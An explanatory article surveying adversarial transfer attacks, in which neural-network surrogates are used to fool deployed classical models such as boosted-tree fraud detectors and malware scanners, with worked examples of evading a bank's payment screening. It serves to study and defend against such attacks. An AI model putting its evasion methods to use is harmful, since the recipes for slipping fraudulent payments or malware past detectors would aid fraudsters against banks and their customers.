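# Attacks on deployed classical machine-learning systems using neural-network surrogates

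## What is a transfer attack, and where are non-neural models in use?

A transfer attack is a way of fooling a machine-learning model without seeing inside it. The attacker builds a second model for the same task, finds changes to an input that make it give wrong answers, and submits the changed input to the real model. Researchers have studied the method mostly on neural networks that recognise images. But many of the models that screen payments, score loans, scan files and watch network traffic are older and simpler than neural networks, and an attacker may still use a neural network as the second model to attack them.

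Suppose a bank screens outgoing payments with gradient-boosted trees, a model made of several hundred small decision trees whose outputs add up to a fraud score. A fraudster has taken over a customer's account and wants to move €600 out of it. He has never seen the bank's model, but he has a file of similar payments, some marked as fraud, and he uses it to train a neural network to tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. Because the network is his own, he can compute how its fraud score would change with a smaller amount, another hour or a different payee. He adjusts the payment until his network classifies it as legitimate, then sends it to the bank. If the payment also passes the bank's model, the attack has transferred.

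Altered rows that fool the surrogate may not fool the deployed model. Even if thousands of altered rows fooled both models in an experiment, that would not show that a fraudster could make the payments those rows describe. A fraudster who could make them might not bother, since tricking the account holder over the phone may be easier.

### How each kind of model reaches a decision

From here on, "classical model" means any machine-learning model that is not a neural network. Its input is a list of numbers called features. For a payment, these might be the amount, the age of the account and whether the payee is new.

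Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a bank trains a fraud model and gets weights of 0.4 per hundred euros, 1.5 for a new payee and −0.3 per year of account age, with a constant of −2. A payment of €600 to a new payee from a two-year-old account then gives z = 2.4 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 2 = 1.3, a fraud probability of about 0.79. If the bank blocks every payment with a probability above 0.5, anyone who knows the weights and the constant can calculate that this payment would pass if the amount were below €275.

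A support vector machine in its simplest form also computes a weighted sum, but training picks the weights whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Only the training examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies. With a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, the boundary can curve.

A nearest-neighbours classifier needs almost no training. It stores the labelled payments, finds the few most similar to the new payment, and gives the new payment the label most of them have.

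A decision tree is a chain of threshold tests, such as whether a payment is over €500 and, if so, whether the payee is new. Every payment ends in one of the tree's leaves, and its fraud probability is the share of fraud among the training payments that ended in the same leaf. Cutting a payment from €600 to €510 therefore changes nothing, but cutting it to €499 sends it down the other branch and may change its fraud probability substantially.

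Single trees are unstable, so practitioners combine many of them into a tree ensemble. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the training data and limits each split to a random subset of the features. Its output is the trees' average or majority vote. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier trees combined. The score is F(x) = F₀ + η(h₁(x) + … + h_M(x)), where F₀ is a starting value, each h is the output of one tree and η is a small factor that limits each tree's influence. The logistic regression curve then converts F(x) into a probability.

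A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The output varies smoothly, or nearly so, with the input, which is useful to an attacker because calculus then gives an input gradient. This is the direction and rate at which the model's loss, the measure of its error, changes as the input changes. Logistic regression has an input gradient too. A tree has no usable gradient, because its output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, class support vector machines, like trees, as non-differentiable. That is true of a support vector machine's label, which flips at the boundary, but the score behind the label usually has a gradient, and other researchers had used it for attacks three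 years earlier.

### The vocabulary of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives the wrong output. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition. For an input x with true label y and a classifier f, the altered input x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that an experiment allows. Researchers choose a norm to measure the change, such as the largest change to any single feature, the number of features changed, or the sum of all the changes. In the paper's example, raising a payment from €100 to €101 lets it evade a fraud model.

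An attack of this sort is an evasion attack, which alters the inputs to a trained model and leaves the training data alone. The target is the deployed model that the attacker wants to fool, and the surrogate is the model he holds and uses in its place. With a neural surrogate he can apply, for instance, the fast gradient sign method, which adds r = ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss) to the input. This moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. He can compute r from the surrogate's gradient without any information from the target.

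A white-box attack requires knowledge of the target's internals and a black-box attack does not, but papers define the categories differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) calls an attack grey-box if the attacker sees the target's confidence score and black-box if the attacker sees only its label. Dyrmishi and colleagues call both black-box, and use grey-box for an attacker who knows something like the architecture or the training data. It is simpler to use "black-box" whenever the attacker doesn't know the internals, and to state separately whether the attacker has query access, the ability to send inputs to the target and see its label or score. An attacker with query access can use the target's replies to guide the attack and may not need a surrogate, but can also build an example on a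 surrogate and then refine it with queries. An attacker without query access has to work on the surrogate alone and rely on the example transferring to the target.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines an example as transferring if it fools the surrogate and also makes the target misclassify. Its fooling rate is the number of examples that fool both models divided by the number that fool the surrogate. Reported rates depend heavily on what is counted as a success and what it is divided by. Suppose the fraudster alters 1,000 fraudulent payments, 800 of them fool his network, and 400 of those 800 also get past the bank's trees. The fooling rate is 50%, but only 40% of all the altered payments fooled both models. If the trees would have passed 100 of the 400 unaltered, the alteration was responsible for only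 300 successes. The formula in Papernot and colleagues' paper would exclude those 100, because it counts only inputs on which the target's answer changes.

Some papers instead report robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Robust accuracy and the attack's success rate add up to 100% only if the attack starts from inputs that the model classified correctly, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out. Any measure should be compared with a random-change baseline, which is the error that random changes of the same size would cause. If random changes get 250 of the thousand payments past the trees, the surrogate accounts for much less of the attack's success than the raw figure suggests.

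Transfer from one neural network to another is the best-studied case, and the only one covered in the survey by Gu and colleagues. Cross-family transfer is transfer between models of different kinds, here from a neural network to a classical model. Feature space contains the rows of numbers that a model receives, and problem space contains the real payments, files and connections from which software computes those rows. An attacker can write any number into a row, but to attack a deployed system he has to send something real, such as a payment, that produces those numbers.

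### Evasion before and after deep learning

Evasion attacks predate the current interest in neural networks. By the mid-2000s researchers were modelling spammers who reword their messages to get past filters, which were then simple statistical classifiers. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines by stepping repeatedly along the gradient, an attack that Rosenberg and colleagues describe for the case of malware. Szegedy and colleagues then set out the same kind of search for neural networks, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced it to a single step with the fast gradient sign method, and most of the field moved to images. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow returned to classical models in 2016. They built adversarial examples against several families of model, tested them on the others (decision trees were the most vulnerable), and attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.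 They concluded that an attacker who cannot see a model's internals can methodically fool every kind of machine-learning model then in use. That claim is very broad for the evidence behind it. The comparison between families used only images of handwritten digits, where an attacker can change any pixel freely. The surrogate in the headline results against Amazon and Google was a logistic regression, so those results do not show what a neural surrogate can do.

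### Where classical models are in use

The clearest count comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in which 118 firms described their uses of AI. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported use cases, more than three times the share of transformer-based models (the neural-network design behind chatbots), which came second at 10%. Random forests and decision trees came next, with linear models, nearest neighbours and older neural-network designs further down. A third of the firms used AI to detect fraud and 37% used it for cybersecurity, the two purposes with the most obvious opponents.

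The survey counts use cases, so a model that screens every card payment in a large bank counts the same as one that sorts internal post. It also reports model types and purposes separately, so we can't tell how many of the fraud detectors are boosted trees. The firms' answers are slightly inconsistent too. They put foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, at 17% of use cases in one question and transformers at 10% in another, although nearly all foundation models are transformers. This discrepancy is too small to overturn gradient boosting's lead.

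It is also two years old. The Bank and the FCA published a fourth survey on 26 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI now makes up 56% of reported AI systems, and compares this with 17% for foundation models in 2024. This comparison is loose. The legal publisher Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. Ten respondents account for 43% of all reported systems.

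Neither account gives a new figure for boosted trees. If boosted trees had kept their 2024 share of systems that are not foundation models, they would now make up about 17% of all systems, down from 32%. Their share could have fallen this far without any firm retiring a tree model, because firms have been adding systems quickly. In 2024, firms expected the median number of use cases to rise from 9 to 21 within three years.

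Generative AI seems to have grown mainly as an addition in office work. Its growth is therefore poor evidence that banks have replaced the models that score payments and loans, though it doesn't prove that they have kept them. In 2024, operations and IT had the most foundation-model use cases, about 30% of the total, and foundation models made up the highest proportion of AI in legal and human-resources departments. Firms rated 12% of foundation-model uses as highly material (high-impact), compared with 16% of all AI uses. By 2026, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support human decisions. Fewer than 10% let agents approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, or planned to.

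Outside finance, there is no comparable count, and the evidence is more mixed. Attackers are most determined to evade models in security. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that image recognition has few real adversaries, while a ransomware developer earns nothing if antivirus software stops the program. They describe some antivirus products built on classical machine learning and others built on deep learning, and researchers have already attacked neural networks that scan files. An attacker who trains a neural surrogate for a file scanner may therefore face a neural network, a classical model, or a combination of the two.

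Neural networks are also coming into use on tabular data, where tree-based models have been strongest. Dyrmishi and colleagues name two recent neural designs, TabM and SwitchTab, and a tabular foundation model, TabPFN. Developers pre-train a tabular foundation model on synthetic tables, and it then classifies new rows using labelled examples that the user supplies with them, without further training. An operator could install published designs like these, and an attacker can also use them as surrogates.

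Operators may not know which kind of model they run. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because outside suppliers had built it. Two years later, third-party systems made up 39% of all reported systems and 53% of the highly material ones.

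## Why can an input built against a neural network fool a decision tree?

A decision tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its input gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow. The same is true of a tree ensemble, although it has many more thresholds. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) adds that finding the smallest change that fools such an ensemble is in general NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, even for an attacker with a full copy of the trees.

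A neural surrogate has a usable gradient at nearly every input, so the fraudster can almost always use it to find a way to change a transaction, such as lowering the amount and choosing an earlier hour. But the gradient comes from a different model, so it is not obvious why the same change should fool the bank's decision trees. The reason is easiest to see for target models that, unlike trees, have a usable gradient.

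### How much a borrowed gradient is worth

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) worked out how much an attacker loses by using the surrogate's gradient in place of the target's. Their attacker knows which features the target uses and has similar data, but cannot query the target.

Call the target's input gradient g and the surrogate's ĝ, both at the same input. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about δ·g: multiply the change in each feature by the target's slope in that feature, and add up the products. The attacker wants this to be as large as possible, but he doesn't know g. So he picks the change of length ε that most raises the loss of his surrogate, which is a step straight along ĝ:

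δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖

Substituting this into δ·g gives the rise in the target's loss:

gain ≈ ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. Since cos θ is at most 1, the gain is at most ε‖g‖, the gain a white-box attacker gets by stepping along g.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient is ĝ = (3, 4), the target's gradient is g = (4, 3), and the attacker takes a step of length ε = 0.5 along ĝ. Both gradients have length 5, so the step is (0.3, 0.4), and the target's loss rises by 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. A white-box attacker would raise it by 2.5. The cosine between the two gradients is 24/25 = 0.96, so the attacker gets 96% of the white-box gain without having seen the target. If the surrogate's gradient were (3, −4), the cosine would be zero and the attacker would gain nothing.

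The result also depends on how the experiment measures the budget. If ε limits the change to each feature separately, the best step is the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the signs of ĝ. The signs of (3, 4) and (4, 3) agree, so the surrogate's step and the white-box step both gain 3.5. If ε limits the sum of all the changes, the attacker should spend the whole budget on the feature with the steepest slope. An attacker using the surrogate's gradient would choose the second feature and gain 1.5, when the first would have gained 2. An attacker who can change only a few features therefore needs a surrogate that ranks them correctly as well as getting the signs right.

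The formula contains two factors. The first is the size of the target's gradients, ‖g‖, which depends only on the target. A target with large gradients is easier to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The second is alignment, the cosine between ĝ and g, which depends on both models. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given input would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of data. If it would change a lot, the direction of ĝ depends partly on the particular sample, and a target trained on other data may not share it.

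Tests of this account used images of handwritten eights and nines. Each target was trained on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900. Every model had two versions, one with weak regularisation and one with strong. Regularisation penalises complexity during training and keeps the model's output smooth. Across all pairs of models with gradients, gradient alignment correlated closely (0.91) with the share of the white-box error that the transfer attack achieved. The correlation was weaker (0.69) on DREBIN, a collection of legitimate and malicious Android apps.

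A target can be hard to fool even when its gradients align well with the surrogate's. The gradient of a strongly regularised neural network had an average cosine of 0.81 with that of a strongly regularised linear support vector machine, but only 0.30 with that of a weakly regularised one. With changes limited to a straight-line distance of 1 over all 784 pixels, the strongly regularised machine misclassified 12% of the images altered using the network, compared with 19% in a white-box attack. The weakly regularised machine misclassified 24%, compared with 96% in a white-box attack. The transferred attack therefore fell much further short of the white-box attack on the weakly regularised machine, but still fooled it twice as often because that machine's gradients were much larger.

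### Why simpler surrogates transfer better

Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average. At a budget of 2, switching from a weakly to a strongly regularised linear support vector machine raised the average error of the twelve targets from 22% to 69%. For logistic regression, the error rose from 31% to 51%, and for neural networks it rose from 56% to 66%. On the Android apps, when the attacker could change ten features, an average of 35% of the malicious apps evaded detection with either neural network. When the attacker could change thirty, 62% evaded detection with the strongly regularised network and 58% with the weakly regularised one. An attacker should probably regularise a neural surrogate, but shouldn't expect gains as large as those for linear models.

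Their explanation is that a weakly regularised model fits the quirks of its training sample, which makes its loss surface irregular. A gradient attack soon stops at a nearby peak, having changed the input only slightly, and other models have no peak there. On a smoother surface, the attack has to change the input more before the surrogate gives the wrong answer, and the direction of that change is more likely to work against other models too.

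Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar pattern with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it resist them. When they attacked ordinary image networks, examples from adversarially trained surrogates cut the targets' accuracy to 27%, and examples from ordinary surrogates cut it to 33%. When the targets were also adversarially trained, accuracy fell to 13% with adversarially trained surrogates and 48% with ordinary ones. All their models were neural networks, so the result supports the advice about surrogates but doesn't show that it holds against trees.

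The effect of the target's smoothness is less clear. Demontis and colleagues found that regularised targets were harder to fool than weakly regularised ones of the same kind, because their gradients were smaller. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) argues that a less smooth target resists transfer better, because its gradients align less well with those of the surrogate, which is typically smooth, although smaller changes are enough to fool it when the attacker can query it. In the formula, smoothing the target lowers ‖g‖ and tends to raise the cosine. Gradient size mattered more for the two support vector machines, but the derivation does not guarantee that it always will.

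### Three trees and a vote

The derivation assumes a differentiable target. For a tree, the gradient g is zero, so the formula predicts that an attack built on any surrogate will have no effect. This is true only of input changes that cross none of the tree's thresholds. Demontis and colleagues often succeeded in attacking random forests, but had to leave them out of their gradient measurements.

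*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that whether a single example transfers depends only on where the target's decision boundary lies relative to the original and altered inputs. This condition also applies to decision trees, because the altered input only has to end up on the wrong side of the boundary, whether that boundary is a smooth curve or made of steps.

Suppose three trees with one split each classify inputs by majority vote. The first votes "fraud" if x₁ is above 0.5, the second if x₂ is above 0.3, and the third if x₁ is above 0.6. The input (0.52, 0.40) is classified as fraud by two votes to one. The attacker has never seen the trees, but he has trained a neural network whose fraud score rises with both features, so he lowers both. Lowering each by 0.05 gives (0.47, 0.35). Because x₁ is now below 0.5, the first tree changes its vote, and the input passes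 by two votes to one.

The same step from (0.58, 0.40) fails. It gives (0.53, 0.35), which crosses no threshold, so the vote stays at two to one for fraud. A step of 0.1 gives (0.48, 0.30), where no tree votes "fraud". The network's direction was right both times, but the attacker couldn't use the network to work out how far to go. This is one reason to use the whole budget. Demontis and colleagues' attack continues after the surrogate's answer flips, until the surrogate's confidence in the wrong answer is as high as the budget allows.

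An attacker who has the trees can recover a gradient by smoothing them. He replaces each test "x is above t" with the curve 1/(1 + e^(−(x−t)/τ)), which climbs gradually from 0 to 1 around t. With τ = 0.1, the total vote at (0.52, 0.40) has a gradient of about (4.6, 2.0). The gradient of a surrogate with equal slopes in both features has a cosine of 0.93 with it, so the account of Demontis and colleagues describes the smoothed trees quite well. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) describes a trade-off in which light smoothing preserves the decision boundary, while heavy smoothing makes the surface easier for a gradient attack to follow. *FOCUS* (2019), a method for explaining a tree ensemble's decisions by finding small changes that would reverse them, takes its gradient from a smoothed copy and uses the original trees to check whether the prediction has changed. A neural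 surrogate can do much the same job as the smoothed copy, but it is likely to be a worse copy because the attacker has to learn it from data, and without query access he can't check the result.

### Fragile trees and successful transfer

The flipped vote at (0.52, 0.40) is weaker evidence for the surrogate than it seems, because the input lay so close to a threshold that a random change could also flip the vote. If an attacker with no surrogate moved each feature up or down by 0.05 at random, two of the four possible combinations, those that lower x₁, would succeed. The surrogate raised the chance of success from one half to certainty.

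In a larger ensemble the surrogate can matter much more. Suppose 101 one-split trees each use a different feature, and 60 of them vote "fraud". The attacker needs to change ten votes to reverse the majority. Twelve of the 60 trees have thresholds within one step of the input, and none of the 41 trees voting against "fraud" do. A surrogate with the correct sign on those twelve features changes all twelve votes, while random signs change at least ten of them only about 2% of the time. A high success rate against trees could therefore come mostly from fragility or mostly from transfer, and a random-change baseline is needed to distinguish them.

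Demontis and colleagues examined their forests and found a tree that classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and as a nine otherwise. The attack changed the tree's classification by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. They explain that training picks thresholds from the values in the data. If a pixel is nearly always black in one class and white in the other, the threshold can be very close to one end of the scale. Here it was about halfway between the two darkest shades, 0 and 1/255, so brightening the pixel by one shade would have crossed it, whether or not the attacker used a surrogate.

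The attack on the digits also changed almost every pixel, so it was likely to cross at least one threshold on every path through a tree. On the Android apps, the attacker could only add features, and at most 30 out of 5,000. Forests were much more robust there than on the digits, and Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the low chance that so few changes would affect all the trees.

The experiments compare surrogates with one another and with white-box attacks, but not with random changes. In the digit experiments, the forests misclassified roughly half of the altered images at the smallest budget, whichever surrogate the attack used. Randomly scrambling the trees' votes could produce that error rate when two classes are equally common. At the largest budget, the best surrogates raised the error to about three quarters. Scrambling alone should not push the error that far above one half,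 so the surrogates were probably giving the attack a useful direction at that budget.

Simplicity helps protect targets that have gradients, but it doesn't protect trees in the same way. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that ordinary boosted trees were much less robust than specially trained ones, no matter how shallow the trees were. Even a shallow tree can have a threshold at 0.002, so raising a feature from 0 to just above 0.002 can send the input down a different branch.

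The size of the changes may also explain why, in experiments by Papernot and colleagues, examples built on one tree transferred relatively poorly to other trees, even though trees were the easiest target for examples built on other kinds of model. The researchers suggested that trees might be robust in this way because they are non-differentiable. Their attack on trees changed the images by only about 1% on average, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on neural networks, logistic regression and support vector machines. A change that just crosses one tree's threshold can easily miss another's, whereas a change ten times larger will cross many thresholds.

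### Do the models rely on the same fragile patterns?

The derivation shows how much aligned gradients help an attack transfer, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that the models have learned the same patterns from the data, and that some of these patterns predict the label well but become unreliable when the input changes slightly.

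A feature here means any number f(x) computed from the input, not only a column in a table. With labels y of +1 and −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose that, in a bank's records, fraudsters mostly moved whole-euro amounts and customers rarely did. Whether the amount is whole is then a useful feature, but changing the amount by one cent reverses it. A neural network and a set of boosted trees trained on such records might both rely on this feature, and the same one-cent change could then fool both.

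To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues started with small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that a trained network put it in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. In one version of the experiment, every class had a fixed wrong partner, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on this set scored 43.7% on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs, where guessing would give 10% and ordinary training gave 95.3%. Learning from the visible content of the training images would have led the network to the wrong answers, so it must have learned something useful from the tiny alterations.

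They connected this to transfer by building a set of this kind with one network and training five network designs on it. The designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. The explanation predicts this result, although five designs is a small sample.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the shared-features explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the correct answer. His examples fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary gradient attack. When he repeated the relabelling test with them, the new network learned almost nothing about the real classes. Ilyas and colleagues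 replied that they had never claimed to explain all adversarial examples, and that this result strengthened the evidence linking transfer to shared features. They seem to be right about transfer, since the examples that carried no useful pattern rarely transferred.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different objection, that the alterations might contain faint traces of robust features and a new network could learn from those instead. He calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the version of the test with random wrong labels. The objection applies less to the version with fixed partners, where the robust features point strongly to the wrong class. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the two kinds of feature are not separate, and that fragile features respond to the same underlying patterns as robust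 ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extended the relabelling test to five sets of medical images and concludes that useful fragile features are widespread in such images.

The criticism that matters most for trees comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which took fragile features from networks trained on labelled images and gave them to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. On the ten-class photographs, the worst-performing method kept only 31% of its normal accuracy when it learned from fragile features alone, and 79% when it learned from robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Shared data is therefore not enough for transfer,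 because how a model learns from the data also matters.

Boosted trees learn from labels, as Ilyas and colleagues' networks did, so this finding could also apply to them. But trees learn by choosing one threshold at a time, and nobody can tell from networks alone whether that leads them to the same fragile patterns. Rosenberg and colleagues nonetheless take Ilyas and colleagues' work, which tested only neural networks on images, to explain why transfer happens regardless of the classifier's architecture.

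Awad and colleagues found that examples built against an adversarially trained network transferred better, which is also hard to explain by shared features. Adversarial training should discourage a network from using fragile features, so its examples should transfer worse. However, their perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale was fairly large and may have been enough to alter features that survive smaller changes.

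The evidence on trees is indirect. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compared ordinary boosted trees with trees trained to withstand small changes to their inputs. On medical records of breast tumours, the robust trees split much less often on measurements such as texture, area and radius. Ordinary trees evidently rely on some measurements that robust training avoids, as one would expect if tabular data also contains useful but fragile features. The comparison doesn't show that a neural network trained on the same records would rely on those measurements too.

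A direct test would be to alter tabular records until a neural network misclassified them, relabel each record with the wrong class the network gave it, and train boosted trees on the result. If the trees then classified unaltered records better than chance, they would have learned from the patterns that the attack on the network exploits. None of the experiments described here trained trees this way.

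## What must the attacker know, hold and be able to do?

The fraudster in the running example starts with a lot of information. He holds a file of labelled payments similar to the bank's, and its columns are the features the bank's model uses. Another attacker might have less, or might also have a way to test payments or a stolen copy of the model. Security researchers set out such assumptions in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

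### Goal, knowledge and capability

Evading a fraud model is an attack on integrity, meaning that a bad input gets past the system while everything else works normally. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish this from attacks on availability, which make a system useless to its legitimate users, and attacks on privacy, which extract information about the system or the people in its data. The fraudster gains when the bank's model passes a fraudulent payment, not when it blocks an honest one. If an experiment counts both errors as successes, some of those successes would be worthless to the fraudster.

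Demontis and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into four items: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. For the bank's model, these are the past payments with their labels, the columns computed from each payment, gradient boosting, and the thresholds and leaf values of the finished trees. A white-box attacker knows all four. The black-box attacker in their experiments knows only the feature set, but can collect data similar to the target's training data.

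An attacker with "no access to the internals" therefore often still knows which features the system uses and has similar data. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker could do without either entirely. Anyone attacking a system knows what task it performs, and has to know what sort of change could affect its features. In their example, an attacker who adds code that never executes changes nothing measured by a malware detector that watches programs run. Similarly, an attacker who knows that a network tells animals apart can infer that it must have been trained on pictures of animals.

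An attacker can easily learn which features an image classifier uses, because they are the pixels, but the features a bank uses to score payments are harder to learn. Suppose the bank counts how many of its customers have paid the same payee this week. A fraudster whose data lacks this column might use his surrogate to choose an account that twenty other victims paid yesterday, which would raise the bank's fraud score even as the surrogate's score fell. An experiment that gives the surrogate and the target the same columns therefore assumes that the attacker already knows the target's features and can compute them.

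Capability covers what the attacker can change and any access he has to the target. Demontis and colleagues write Φ(x) for the set of inputs he can produce from a starting input x. The fraudster can choose the amount, the hour and the payee, but he can't make the account older. Access to the target differs most from one attacker to another.

### His own data and no queries

The attacker with the least access can't test an attack against the target before launching it. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a malware author who can't run the victim's scanner.

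The attacker prepares the attack on his own computer, so the preparation leaves no trace on the operator's systems. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) calls transfer attacks perfectly stealthy for this reason, but notes that their success rates are limited. The attacker can learn whether an example transfers only by submitting it, and each failure is a blocked payment. If 40% of his altered payments get past the bank's tree-based model, and attempts are independent, he should expect an average of 1.5 blocked payments before his first success.

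Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attacks can become much weaker when the attacker's data overlaps less with the target's. They sort attacks by whether that overlap is complete, partial or absent. They found the most work on attackers whose surrogates had learned from the same data as the target or from the same source. They found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they think this may be the most relevant case in practice. A fraudster with payment data from a different bank would be in this position.

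Attackers on image models can often download a ready-made surrogate, but Suya and colleagues warn in their survey that this may not be possible in other fields, especially security. A tabular foundation model might partly fill the gap, but it still needs labelled examples of the task. The survey covers only image research up to 2023, so it can't show how well a fraudster would do with another bank's payment data.

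### Training a surrogate from labels alone

A customer whose bank accepts or blocks a payment has seen the model's label, provided nothing else in the system made the decision. An attacker who can collect many such labels doesn't need labelled data of his own. Papernot and colleagues start with 100 unlabelled inputs, send them to the target and train a first surrogate on the labels that come back. It is a poor copy, but a neural surrogate has gradients, and the attacker uses them to choose what to ask next. For every input x in his set, he adds a new one:

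x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ s(x))

Here s(x) is the surrogate's output for the class that the target assigned to x, and λ is a small step, 0.1 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker has the target label the new inputs, retrains the surrogate on the larger set, and repeats. The new inputs lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so he can learn whether the target's label changes there too.

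Every round doubles the set, and each input requires one query. Starting from n inputs, the attacker has made n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 inputs and three rounds, this is 100 × 2³ = 800, the number used for the main results against Amazon and Google. Ten rounds would take 102,400. To avoid this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first three rounds and then add only 400 inputs a round, each built from a randomly chosen member of the set. Ten rounds then take 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600 queries. They also reverse the sign of λ every three rounds.

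They tried the method on five targets that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the share of test images on which the neural surrogate and the target gave the same label. With ten digits, random guessing would match the target on about 10% of images.

| Target | Basic method | With alternating steps | With alternating steps and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.0% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
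| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Support vector machine | 79.7% | 83.8% | 77.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.8% | 85.7% | 82.5% |
| Decision tree | 62.8% | 61.1% | 48.6% |

The surrogates copied the decision tree much less well than the other targets. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this is because trees are non-differentiable, but so is nearest neighbours, which the network copied about as well as logistic regression. Another possible reason is that changing one pixel can flip a single tree's label, and a smooth network trained on a few thousand points will miss many of these jumps. If so, a forest or a boosted ensemble might be easier to copy, because it combines many trees and each jump has less effect on the output. The experiment did not test this, because it included no tree ensembles, the models that banks use most.

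Other surrogates did worse. Logistic regression stopped improving after only about four rounds, or 1,600 queries, and matched just 34% to 42% of the tree's labels. Support vector machines matched 80% of the labels of another support vector machine but only 12% of the neural network's, barely better than guessing.

A surrogate can be useful even if it copies the target poorly. The decision tree was the hardest target to copy, but it was also the easiest to fool in Papernot and colleagues' comparison between model families. The surrogates in that comparison, however, had learned from the original training images and not from the target's labels. The surrogate needs to be right about which way to push the inputs the attacker wants to alter, but it can be wrong about many others. A surrogate can also agree with the target on most inputs and still be useless. If 1% of payments are fraudulent,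 a surrogate that labels every payment legitimate will agree with an accurate fraud model about 99% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues stress that the attacker needs only 100 inputs and no knowledge of the target's type or training data, but those 100 inputs were images from the same collection as the target's training images. A fraudster using this method would have to make 800 payments with the amounts and times that its formula produced, and the bank would have a record of each one.

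### Attacking the trees without a surrogate

The attacker can also use the labels to attack the target directly. A label-only attack usually starts from an input the target accepts and moves it towards the input the attacker wants to send, checking at each step that the target still accepts it. The attack doesn't need the target's gradient, so it works on trees.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* compares two such attacks, SignOPT and HopSkipJump, with an exact method that finds the smallest change capable of fooling the ensemble. On boosted trees that classify digits, the largest change to any pixel was 13.9 times the minimum with SignOPT and 8.4 times with HopSkipJump. On five tabular datasets, including medical records, forest surveys and particle physics, the average change was at most about three times the minimum, but on a dataset of web spam it was at least 16 times.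 Trees are difficult for these attacks because the decision boundary is full of corners. An attack that follows the boundary in small steps gets stuck in a corner when every small step would take it further from the original input. Each round of either attack uses between 100 and 632 queries.

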